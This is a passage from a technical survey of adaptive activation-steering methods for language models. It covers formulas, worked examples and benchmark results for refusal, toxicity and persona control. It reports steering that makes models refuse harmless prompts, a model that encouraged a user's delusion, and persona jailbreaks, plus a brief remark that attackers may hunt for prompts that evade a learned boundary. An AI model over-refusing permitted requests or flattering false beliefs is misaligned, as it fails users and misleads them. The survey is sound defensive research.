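Multiplying by $\Delta$ turns any activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ into $(h_3, 0, h_3)$. The harmful prompt gets (2, 0, 2), which is $r$. The harmless prompts get (0, 0, 0), so steering leaves them unchanged however large $\alpha$ is. The same is true of harmless prompts outside the sample if their activations are linear combinations of the sampled harmless activations, because the third entry of any such combination is also zero.

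A harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind, with activation (2, 1, 1), gets (1, 0, 1), which is half a refusal vector. If its third entry were 3, it would get one and a half refusal vectors, more than the harmful prompt gets. If the entry were −2, it would get $-r$, a push away from refusal. The harmless sample had no component along the third axis, so only harmful prompts determined the map there, and the map steers every prompt in proportion to its third entry. A component along a fourth axis that neither sample used would add no steering, because the penalty keeps unneeded entries of the map at zero. Harmless prompts are therefore at risk of being steered when they differ from the harmless sample along the same axes as harmful prompts do.

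With real data, the protection is only approximate. Sheng and colleagues sampled about 14,000 harmless prompts, and that many activations will normally span all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving no exact null space. They typically use the 60 percent of directions in which the harmless activations are smallest as an approximate null space, so harmless prompts still get a small push.

The matrix is also simpler than it looks. Since every column of $R$ is the same vector, the solution always has the form $\Delta = r\,w^\top$ for some vector $w$ in the approximate null space, and the edit becomes

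$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,r.$$

AlphaSteer thus adds a fixed refusal vector whose strength depends linearly on the activation. In the example, $w$ = (0, 0, 0.5). The strength has no upper limit and can be negative, unlike a DSAS reading, which stays between 0 and 1.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on 100 harmful questions combined with seven kinds of jailbreak that they had kept out of the training data. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised the average share of attacks that failed from 20.6 to 97.3 percent. Adding the refusal vector at a constant strength stopped every attack, but cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 96 percent to 1. With AlphaSteer, accuracy was 95 percent. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4 percent of safe XSTest questions without steering, 4.0 percent with the constant vector and 91.2 percent with AlphaSteer.

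These are the best selectivity results among the original papers in this section, but the harmless sample resembled some of the test data. It included 900 problems from a math training set, and two of the four benchmarks for harmless use were made up of math problems.

### Learned strengths and chosen directions

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) reach almost the same formula as the simplified AlphaSteer in a different way. Their method, CLAS, adds a fixed vector $d$ with strength $c \cdot h + c_0$ at every layer and token. They learn $c$ and $c_0$ by training the steered model to predict ten example replies that show the desired behavior, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. This removes the need to search for a strength by hand, but the direction $d$ still comes from a probe trained on 50 to 200 labeled prompts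 per task.

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks and four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It did better than a constant strength in nearly every combination. It could also vary the strength within a reply. When Llama 3.1 8B filled in a structured record, CLAS made one field more positive and another more negative while the model copied a third unchanged, which no constant strength can do.

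In the same experiments, however, DSAS did no better than a constant strength. Hsu and colleagues attribute this partly to DSAS multiplying all its probes' outputs by one shared number, which prevents developers from tuning the strength layer by layer. Another reason may be that every test prompt called for the target behavior, so DSAS had little to gain from reducing the strength on some inputs. In the toxicity experiments, only some text needed steering.

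A separate network can also set the strength. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, *Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Al-Anwar, 2025) uses a controller network to predict one strength for each input and applies it to all tokens. A network can represent nonlinear relations, but a single strength per input can't adjust when a reply needs steering in one sentence and not in the next.

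Other methods change the direction of the edit. The per-dimension gates in *GAPS*, introduced above, follow the rule

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(s \odot m(h) \odot v\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $g$ is an ordinary gate for the whole token, such as the DSAS probe. An entry of $s$ is 1 if that dimension reliably separates desired from undesired examples, and this never changes. An entry of $m(h)$ is 1 if the dimension's current value is more probable under a bell curve fitted to the undesired examples than under one fitted to the desired examples. On Gemma 3 4B, DSAS cut the rate of toxic completions from 6.52 to 3.52 percent, and adding these gates cut it to 0.48 percent within the same limit on capability loss.

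*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a short list of steering directions. It sorts the desired and undesired examples into two to six clusters each at selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), then pairs the clusters so that the directions from undesired to desired are as similar as possible. For each input, it picks the direction most closely aligned with the current activation, or the one belonging to the nearest cluster.

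The main test of IDEEA was TruthfulQA, where a model can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment". Unsteered Llama 2 7B refused 36.5 percent of the questions in this way. ITI, which uses a fixed vector, lowered this to 31 percent, and IDEEA, which adapts the direction to the input, lowered it to 8 percent. The gap between the two methods is not strong evidence for adapting the direction, because SEA, which applies the same operation to every input, also lowered refusals to about 8 percent and had a better combined score for truth and informativeness on that model. IDEEA's combined score was the best on four of the six models tested, which is better support for choosing the direction from the input.

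| Method | Reading | Examples used to fit the rule | Can a later reading include an earlier edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | Probe's confidence at each token | 64 labeled sentences | Yes, across layers and tokens |
| AdaSteer | Prompt's position along two directions | Prompts with measured strengths | No |
| AlphaSteer | Part of the activation outside the harmless sample | About 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts | Yes, across layers |
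| CLAS | A learned weighted sum of the activation | 10 example replies | Yes, across layers and tokens |
| GAPS | Each dimension's current value | Desired and undesired examples | Yes, across tokens |
| IDEEA | Best-aligned direction or nearest cluster | Desired and undesired examples | Yes, across layers and tokens |

Most of these schedules therefore run inside a loop, but none compares its reading with a setpoint. If the strength is too low, the rule has no term that adds up the shortfall and corrects it.

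### When the reading stops tracking the need

A probe's confidence is a poor measure of how far an activation lies past the decision boundary, because it levels off near 1. In DSAS, a raw score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 and a raw score of 8 gives 1.00, so an activation twice as far past the boundary gets practically the same steering. DSAS can therefore separate toxic text from ordinary text and still steer very toxic text too little.

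A harder problem for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer is that harmless prompts can resemble harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *PatchBench* on prompts chosen to expose this problem. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. Another model then wrote variations on each request. Five kept its structure but gave it a harmless purpose, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent context.

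| Model | Harmless variations not refused, unsteered (%) | With AlphaSteer | With AdaSteer | MMLU change, AlphaSteer (points) | MMLU change, AdaSteer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 94.2 | 84.4 | −4.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2 | 95.8 | 96.0 | −10.3 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 73.8 | 65.3 | −2.5 | −5.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8 | 94.8 | 86.7 | −10.2 | −4.0 |

On three models, AlphaSteer refused few of the harmless variations. On Llama, it refused about a quarter of them and AdaSteer refused about a third, although both methods had appeared to have almost no side effects on that model in their original papers. Both methods raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts, as intended, from 18–40 percent to 66–93 percent.

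On Llama, AlphaSteer often refused a harmless prompt for sharing the harmful request's structure, but rarely for sharing its words. As in the three-number example, this would be expected if the harmless sample contained few prompts with such structures. The MMLU losses also fit this explanation, since the sample included math problems and AlphaSteer had preserved math scores, while MMLU covers many other subjects. The explanation is an inference, which could be tested directly by measuring how far the refused prompts lie outside the harmless sample. Canesse and colleagues also used mostly different models and tuned the methods themselves, so part of the damage may come from their settings.

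Shared words also caused substantial losses for AdaSteer on Llama. Its harmlessness direction comes from averages over ordinary borderline prompts, and a question that repeats the key terms of a weapons request may be too close to the harmful average for a linear function to set strong enough steering toward compliance.

### Rules fitted on too few examples

Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe can separate 64 points perfectly in such a space even if the labels are random. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues guard against this overfitting by projecting the activations onto their five main directions of variation before fitting the probes. On 600 new comments from the same source as the training sentences, the probes were right 76 to 80 percent of the time, and their predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies.

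Another experiment made the training data useless by adding more and more random noise to the training activations. The probe's output drifted toward 0.5 for every token, so DSAS became always-on steering at half strength. This is no worse than the underlying steering method, but it brings back the side effects that DSAS was supposed to remove. One remedy is to multiply the strength at each layer by $\max(0,\, 2A - 1)$, where $A$ is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. This turns off steering at layers where the probe is no better than chance and halves it where the probe is 75 percent accurate.

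Noise is easier to handle than one-sided data, however, because it lowers the probe's confidence. A small sample that is clean but one-sided would make the probe confidently wrong on inputs the sample did not cover, and testing on held-out sentences from the same sample would not reveal this.

AlphaSteer is more vulnerable to small samples because how well it protects harmless content depends on how much of the activation space its harmless examples cover. Thirty-two harmless activations can span at most 32 of 4,096 dimensions, so the map may treat harmless content as harmful in at least 4,064 dimensions. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that the method tends to overfit when data are scarce, but their results are mixed. In their toxicity test, AlphaSteer produced a higher percentage of toxic completions than constant vector addition on Gemma 2 2B (6.9 against 4.5 percent) and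 Qwen 2.5 7B (16.3 against 14.2 percent), and a lower percentage on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (11.4 against 13.7 percent).

CLAS learned its steering strengths from only ten examples per task, perhaps because each reply supplies many tokens to learn from and the training objective rewards the behavior itself, whereas a label only marks whether the behavior is present. Hsu and colleagues drew the test prompts from the same sources as the examples, so the result provides little evidence of how well CLAS works on unfamiliar prompts.

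### Edits that change the next reading

Developers usually fit a schedule on the activations of an unsteered model. Once steering starts, the later layers receive activations that differ from those used to fit the schedule. Wang and colleagues describe this as a limitation of IDEEA, because edits at early heads change the inputs to deeper heads, and the clusters fitted at those deeper heads may no longer apply.

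Whether the shift does harm depends on which way the edit moves the reading. In DSAS the edit lowers the reading, so later edits are weaker. In the three-number AlphaSteer example the edit raises it, because the refusal vector (2, 0, 2) has a component along the third axis, which sets the strength. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, each edit multiplies the reading $w \cdot h$ by 1.5. If the next layers kept the activation unchanged and used the same map, the unfamiliar harmless prompt would have readings of 0.5, 0.75, 1.13, 1.69 and 2.53 at five successive layers. It would end with a stronger push than the harmful prompt received at the first layer. A sampled harmless prompt would stay at zero. In a real model each layer has its own map and adds its own changes, so the reading might grow or shrink. A developer could check by comparing the readings with steering on and off.

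The best evidence on the size of this problem comes from a second version of DSAS, in which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the probes and the LinEAS edits together with steering switched on. These probes learned from activations that earlier edits had already shifted, so if the mismatch were serious, they should have done clearly better than probes fitted on the unsteered model. They did slightly better on Gemma 2 2B (1.6 percent toxic completions against 2.3) and slightly worse on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (5.2 percent against 4.0). On the 7B model, the difference was within 0.1 percentage points.

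That result covers only the shift from layer to layer, not from token to token, because the training used fixed sentences. CLAS has the same gap because it is trained on replies that the steered model did not write. During use, the probe is applied to text that the steered model wrote, including any repetition or odd phrasing that the steering caused.

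## Steering only when an activation crosses a boundary

Most of the schedules above steer every input at least slightly. For example, the probe in DSAS never returns exactly zero. Other methods define a permitted region of activation space, such as all activations whose toxicity score is below some limit. The basic version leaves activations inside the region unchanged and moves those outside it to the nearest point on the boundary.

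### The smallest correction

The simplest region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. It contains the activations $h$ that satisfy $w \cdot h \le b$, where $w$ is a direction that measures the unwanted concept and $b$ is the limit.

An activation over the limit has to come down to a score of $b$. As shown earlier for a direction of length one, the smallest edit that reaches a given score runs along the direction itself. Dividing by $\lVert w \rVert^2$ extends this to a $w$ of any length:

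$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h - b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

For $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), $h$ = (2, 1) and $b$ = 1.5, the score is 2.0, which is 0.5 over the limit. Because $w$ has length one, the rule subtracts 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), leaving $h'$ = (1.7, 0.6) with a score of 1.5. Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together changes neither the region nor the edit, so $w$ = (3, 4) and $b$ = 7.5 give the same result.

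A single formula covers activations on both sides of the boundary:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\; w \cdot h - b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The excess $w \cdot h - b$ determines both whether to edit an activation and by how much, so the edit shrinks to zero as the score approaches the limit. A threshold gate with a fixed push changes abruptly at the limit. If it subtracts 0.5 from every score above 1.5, a score of 1.51 drops to 1.01 while a score of 1.49 is unchanged. The smallest correction lowers 1.51 only to 1.50. Scores that hover around the limit therefore cause only tiny changes from token to token, which avoids the flicker described earlier.

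The rule enforces an upper limit rather than a setpoint, so it never raises a low score. It also doesn't cap the size of the push. The activation (5, 5) has a score of 7.0 and gets a push of 5.5, which may be large enough to degrade the text.

### LiSeCo and its guarantee

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, apply this correction at many layers. Their method, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), trains a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic, negative or in English. The developer picks the highest acceptable probability $p$, which corresponds to a limit on the probe's raw score of

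$$b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50 percent gives a limit of 0, and 10 percent gives about −2.2. LiSeCo can also enforce a lower limit, which keeps the probability within a range.

Ideally, the controller would choose the edits for all layers together to minimize their total size, accounting for how each edit changes the activations in later layers. That would require a slow optimization for every token. Cheng and colleagues instead solve the problem separately at each layer, which yields the half-space formula. The total size of the edits may therefore be larger than necessary, even though each edit is the smallest for its own layer.

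One version of the abstract says that the edit is guaranteed "in probability" to steer the *output* into the allowed region. The NeurIPS version, in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, gives this guarantee only for trajectories, meaning the sequence of activations. The second wording is accurate because the probability is the probe's own estimate, which the edit brings within the limit by construction. The theorem does not bound how often the text will be toxic.

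In experiments on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the probe scores landed in the chosen range every time, for ranges centered anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. Tighter limits led to fewer toxic or negative texts. When the unsteered model would have written something acceptable, LiSeCo barely changed how natural the text was, whereas a constant vector or a written instruction could make it less natural.

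The best results came from a very strict limit of 0.5 percent on the predicted probability of harm, which corresponds to a raw score of about −5.3. At this limit, the method edits even activations that the probe scores as 99 percent likely to be harmless. Leaving activations inside the region unchanged therefore keeps the intervention small only if ordinary activations fall inside it.

### From the probe's score to the text

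Cheng and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over to the text only if the probe at a layer agrees with a judge who reads the model's final output, for every possible activation. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. The natural text used to train a probe produces activations that cover only a small part of activation space, and the edit itself can move an activation out of that part.

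A test of which layers to steer shows how large the gap can be between the probe's score and the generated text. The test used LiSeCo to make a model continue in Spanish. When LiSeCo corrected only the last layer, just before the model chose its next token, the probe's score there was within the limit by construction, but a separate language classifier gave the text an average probability of only 0.40 to 0.45 of being Spanish. Correcting every layer from the eighth onward raised this to between 0.92 and 0.99.

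A likely reason is that the last layer still contains information about English that the probe doesn't use. A direction can be good enough to detect a property without being the one the model uses to produce it. For toxicity and sentiment, even the most extreme limits left some unwanted text. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that a property can be easy to read linearly but still hard to control linearly.

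*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers indirect support from a different task, getting models to admit that they don't know an answer. A probe transferred from one model to another achieved 89 to 96 percent of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe at detecting such questions. A steering vector transferred the same way had only 30 to 79 percent of the effect of the second model's own vector, so a direction that is good enough for detection is evidently not always good enough for control.

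### A calibrated margin and the option to abstain

Hedström and colleagues took a different approach to guarantees in 2025 with MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention). MERA uses linear probes to estimate the model's error and corrects an activation only when the estimate passes a calibrated threshold. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write the steering strength, for a vector $v$ that points toward the desired behavior, as

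$$\alpha = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\lambda - v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right).$$

This is the half-space correction with the sign reversed, so that $\lambda$ is a minimum for a desirable score.

MERA differs in how it chooses the threshold. According to *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), it calibrates the threshold using Hoeffding's inequality and steers only if the calibrated threshold guarantees an improvement. The inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

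For illustration, score each calibration question as +1 if steering corrects the answer, −1 if it spoils it and 0 if nothing changes. With $n$ independent questions, the true average gain is at least

$$\text{observed gain} - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta$. For 500 questions and $\delta$ = 5 percent, the subtracted margin is 11 percentage points. An observed gain of 8 points would therefore not be enough to justify steering. With 2,000 questions the margin falls to 5.5 points and the same gain would qualify. A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one needs a larger margin, since one of them may look good by luck.

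LiSeCo's guarantee holds for every activation but concerns only the probe. A MERA-style guarantee concerns whether steering helps, but only on average and for inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration questions. Neither guarantee ensures that a particular reply will be acceptable.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that MERA, unlike DSAS, has no separate control set and treats the text it should protect as identical to the target text. When the target is as narrow as refusal, the rule may therefore push ordinary helpful answers toward refusal.

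### Limiting how far the push goes

MERA's formula calculates how much steering an activation needs, but not how much it can tolerate. To determine that limit, In-Distribution Steering (IDS), by Vogels and colleagues, defines a region of activation space. IDS collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behavior and keeps the main directions in which those activations vary. It then measures how far an activation is from their average using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it lies in a direction where the examples vary little. The region is an ellipsoid just large enough to contain 95 percent of the examples.

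IDS then applies the *largest* strength that leaves the activation inside the region. In the formality example, suppose the region is a circle of radius 2 around the formal average, (5, 6). Moving from (2, 1) along $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation enters the circle after 3.9 units and leaves it after 7.7. The smallest correction would stop at 3.9, but IDS continues to 7.7. It would move even an activation that started at the center by 2 units. If the path misses the region, IDS stops at the point on the path closest to it. IDS therefore always steers, even when the activation starts inside the region, and uses the boundary to limit the strength.

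The table averages results over six models that wrote open-ended text. The first number is the share of unaligned replies that steering corrected, and a negative value means steering made aligned replies unaligned. The second number is perplexity.

| Task | IDS | MERA's formula | Constant strength of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.25 / 4.5 | 0.27 / 4.8 | 0.06 / 4.2 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.52 / 3.9 | 0.49 / 3.7 | 0.05 / 3.6 |
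| Refusal | 0.86 / 5.8 | −0.22 / 14.5 | 0.84 / 5.1 |

MERA's formula matched IDS on the first two tasks but failed on the refusal task, where one reply was mostly the word "here". On that task, its average steering strength on Gemma 2 2B was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for IDS. Vogels and colleagues attribute the failure to strong corrections that accumulate over layers and tokens.

That explanation fits the formula's lack of a maximum, but the comparison isn't a fair test of MERA. Vogels and colleagues set $\lambda$ on a collection of spam text messages and used it for every task. They also replaced MERA's error probes with difference-in-means vectors, so they tested the correction without the task-specific calibration that is supposed to make it safe. The two methods were much closer on single-token answers, where damage can't build up. Adaptation also isn't always needed, since in the refusal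 row a constant strength did about as well as IDS and produced more natural text.

### Curved boundaries and barrier functions

A flat boundary can't curve around a region or enclose it. Control engineers describe more general regions with a barrier function $B$, which is positive in the desirable region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. A region is forward invariant if a system that enters it never leaves. One way to ensure this is to keep $B$ increasing.

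Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, define the barrier from two sets of examples as

$$B(h) = \log \frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the densities of desirable and undesirable activations. If both sets form round clouds of the same size, $B$ is linear and steering along its slope amounts to adding the difference-in-means vector. ODESteer instead fits $B$ with products of activation entries as well as the entries themselves, so the boundary can curve and the best direction depends on where the activation is.

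The method moves the activation in small steps, recalculating the direction of steepest increase after each one. In the limit of very small steps, this is the differential equation

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{\nabla B(h)}{\lVert \nabla B(h) \rVert}.$$

Along this path $B$ rises at the rate $\lVert \nabla B \rVert$, which is positive wherever the slope isn't zero. The claim of forward invariance is based on this increase. But $t$ measures progress through a calculation at a single layer for a single token, before the rest of the model runs, so the equation doesn't prevent the next layer from undoing the change. The calculation stops at a fixed time $T$ even if the activation hasn't reached the boundary, and it also moves activations that started in the desirable region.

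On TruthfulQA, ODESteer raised Llama 3.1 8B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 45.0 percent without steering to 63.2 percent. ITI, which uses a fixed direction from a linear probe, scored 54.4 percent. Zhao, Sun and colleagues credit ODESteer's performance partly to feedback, because each step responds to the result of the one before. Their ablation suggests that the shape of the boundary matters far more than this repeated correction. A version that used the curved boundary but took only one step scored 62.1 percent, and on all three models in the ablation it achieved more than four fifths of ODESteer's gain over ITI.

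*BarrierSteer* (2026) also learns nonlinear constraints, treating safety classifiers on the activations as barrier functions, but it targets unsafe trajectories during generation. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* applies the same idea outside the model, using a neural barrier function to filter out harmful queries as a conversation develops instead of acting on the model's activations.

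### Capping activations along the Assistant axis

The most concrete safety application so far concerns a model's persona. Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant but can slip into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations while they answered normally and while they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The Assistant axis is the average activation during normal answers minus the average across the roles.

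Their method, activation capping, keeps the projection onto this axis from falling below a floor $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0).$$

This is the half-space correction for a minimum if $v$ has length one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, explains that constantly steering toward the Assistant also reduces jailbreaks but risks hurting capabilities, so the researchers developed the lighter intervention.

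Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 sampled replies, which gave the best balance of safety and capability among the four percentiles they tried. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The floor was close to the average projection of normal Assistant replies. If these replies are spread evenly around that average, the cap alters about half of them, though mostly by small amounts.

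Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so at least a quarter of them must still have worked with capping.

Lu and colleagues measured capability on 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 general knowledge questions, 1,000 math problems and 171 tests of emotional intelligence. Overall performance did not decline, and it improved slightly under some settings. They used these same benchmarks and jailbreaks to choose the layers and the floor, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to move away from the Assistant. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that lowered the projection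 most.

They also replayed conversations in which models had gradually gone wrong. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, Qwen gave more measured replies to the same messages. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis quite well (it explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation) but was a poor predictor of the change since the previous reply. This helps explain why a rule without memory can work here.

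Distance from the Assistant is only a proxy for harm. Across prompts that assigned a role, the projection had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, so a floor on this axis restrains both, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

All these methods learn their boundary from examples, and that boundary may be wrong for the inputs that matter most. LiSeCo's Spanish experiment tested this on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the average probability that the steered text was in Spanish.

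| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. Its probe had been trained to separate English from Spanish, with no examples of other languages, so an activation could probably satisfy the limit by being unlike English. A safety probe can have the same fault. If its harmless examples are all polite refusals and recipes, it may classify an unfamiliar kind of harmful text as permitted because the text doesn't resemble the harmful examples.

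The usual response is to calibrate the threshold, as MERA does, or to set it from percentiles, as IDS and capping do. Calibration shifts the boundary without rotating it. Suppose a harmful activation is at (−2, 3) and a harmless one at (3, 0). With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), their scores are 1.2 and 1.8. Any limit low enough to correct the harmful activation also corrects the harmless one, and by a larger amount. The direction (0, 1) would separate them easily, with scores of 3 and 0, but adjusting $b$ doesn't change $w$. A curved boundary like ODESteer's can fit more arrangements, but its position is also a guess where there are no examples.

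A small error in the position of the boundary is less serious than it would be for a gate. If the limit should be 1.3 and is set at 1.5, each correction is too small by at most 0.2, whereas a gate with a fixed push would omit the entire push for scores between 1.3 and 1.5. Large errors are more serious because a harmful activation well inside the permitted region gets no correction, and attackers have an incentive to look for prompts that produce one. A statistical margin also assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration examples, which isn't true of attackers' prompts.

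MERA can abstain from steering when the evidence is weak, which is sensible if the unsteered model's behavior is acceptable, as it may be on a multiple-choice test. But if the model readily gives out dangerous instructions, abstaining leaves that behavior unchanged.

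## Feedback from layer to layer

Most of the boundary rules compute each layer's edit separately, without predicting how later layers will transform it. PID Steering and A-LQR treat the layers as successive steps of one system, so an edit at one layer changes the error at the next.

### How an error passes through a layer

PID Steering, by Nguyen and colleagues, starts from pairs of prompts in which one prompt has the desired property and the other lacks it. Let $x_i^+(k)$ and $x_i^-(k)$ be the two activations of pair $i$ at layer $k$, and let the error $e_i(k)$ be the first minus the second. The controller adds the same edit $u(k)$ to every undesired activation, and layer $k$ then transforms the sum:

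$$x_i^-(k+1) = f_i^{(k)}\big(x_i^-(k) + u(k)\big).$$

A layer is nonlinear, but a matrix called the Jacobian describes its response to small changes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit change in one input number. Let $A_i(k)$ be the Jacobian at the desired activation. After the edit, the undesired activation differs from the desired one by $u(k) - e_i(k)$, so the layer's two outputs differ by about $A_i(k)$ times that amount. The next error is therefore

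$$e_i(k+1) \approx A_i(k)\,\big(e_i(k) - u(k)\big).$$

Averaging over the pairs gives the recursion behind the method:

$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,e(k) - A(k)\,u(k) + w(k), \qquad w(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(A_i(k)-A(k)\big)\big(e_i(k)-e(k)\big).$$

Here $e$ and $A$ are averages. The disturbance $w$ appears because the average of products differs from the product of averages. Suppose two pairs have errors of 1 and 3, and the layer multiplies them by 0.6 and 1.0. The average error after the layer is 1.8, but the average multiplier times the average error is 1.6, so $w$ is 0.2.

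The disturbance also includes the error of the linear approximation. This error grows roughly with the square of the gap left after the edit, so a controller that steers too far increases the disturbance.

### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

PID Steering computes each edit from the current error, the sum of the earlier errors and the latest change:

$$u(k) = K_p\, e(k) + K_i \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e(j) + K_d\,\big(e(k) - e(k-1)\big).$$

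With the proportional term alone, the recursion becomes $e(k+1) = (1-K_p)A(k)e(k) + w(k)$. If $K_p = 1$, each edit moves the average undesired activation onto the average desired one, but the next layer introduces a new error of $w(k)$. Proportional control therefore leaves a steady-state error, as in the earlier scalar example.

The integral term removes that error by moving the average activation just far enough past the target that the layer's own disturbance brings it back to the target. The derivative term weakens the edit when the error is falling quickly, which limits overshoot.

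In a scalar example of how the terms interact, every layer has $A = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$, and the starting error is 1.

| Terms used | Error at the next six layers |
|---|---|
| Proportional ($K_p = 1$) | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| With integral ($K_i = 0.3$) | 0.10, −0.17, −0.20, −0.15, −0.10, −0.06 |
| With derivative as well ($K_d = 0.1$) | 0.10, −0.09, −0.18, −0.16, −0.13, −0.08 |

The overshoot comes from the starting error. The first edit removes that error, but its value stays in the sum, which is about three times the 0.37 needed to cancel $w$. It takes several negative errors to bring the sum down. In this example, the derivative term lowers the peak only slightly and makes the error take longer to settle.

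Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tracked the average error through a randomly initialized 150-layer model and a trained Qwen 2.5 3B. Proportional control left a lasting error. The integral term removed it but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

### Stability and the part an edit can reach

Let $M$ be the most that any layer's average Jacobian can stretch a vector, $q$ the largest stretch by $(1-K_p)A(k)$, and $h$ the integral gain. Nguyen and colleagues state that the loop with proportional and integral terms is stable if

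$$q + Mh < 1.$$

At $K_p = 1$, $q$ is zero and the condition becomes $h < 1/M$. For Gemma 2 2B, the reported limit on the integral gain is 0.1355, which implies that some layer can stretch a vector by a factor of about 7.4.

The proof has a sign error. It bounds the sizes of the error and the stored sum with the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} q & Mh \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose characteristic polynomial ends in $q - Mh$, whereas the proof has $q + Mh$. With the correct sign, $H$ has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive $h$, so the bound grows from layer to layer and establishes nothing.

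The error can also grow when the condition is met. In a one-number system with $A = -0.5$, $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.2$, $q + Mh$ is only 0.1, yet the error eventually grows by about 9 percent per layer. Because $A$ is negative, each stored correction pushes in the wrong direction. For Gemma, the published range of safe integral gains runs from −0.1355 to 0.1355, and the negative gains cause the same problem when $A$ is positive.

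For a single number with a constant positive $A$ and $K_p$ no greater than 1, the condition is exactly right for positive integral gains. Nguyen and colleagues report that the layers preserved the sign of the error along its initial direction. The condition is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing gains, but not a guarantee for a real model.

Even a stable integral term cannot cancel every disturbance. The edit enters before the layer and comes out as $A(k)u(k)$, so it can offset only disturbances that $A(k)$ can produce. Suppose a layer multiplies the first entry of an activation by 0.8 and erases the second, and the disturbance is (0.1, 0.1). An edit of 0.125 in the first entry cancels the first entry of the disturbance. No edit before the layer can affect the second entry of the disturbance, which recurs at every such layer. The integral sum for that entry keeps growing, which makes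 the edit larger without reducing the error.

Few directions should be completely unreachable in a real model, because the residual stream carries an edit forward unless a layer writes its opposite. But if a layer nearly erases a direction, canceling even a small disturbance along it takes a large edit.

Long-run stability matters less when feedback runs from layer to layer than when it runs over generated tokens, as in the loop Eshraghi and colleagues study, because an unstable controller may do little harm over a few dozen layers.

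### Toxicity tests of PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues added their controller to Mean-AcT, an earlier method that adds the difference between two averages at each layer. The sequential form of Mean-AcT recomputes each difference after applying the edits at earlier layers. PID Steering extends this sequential form, which is a proportional controller.

Each model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. A classifier and a language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, each judged the continuations. The table shows averages over ten runs.

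| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, model judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Perplexity of own text | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
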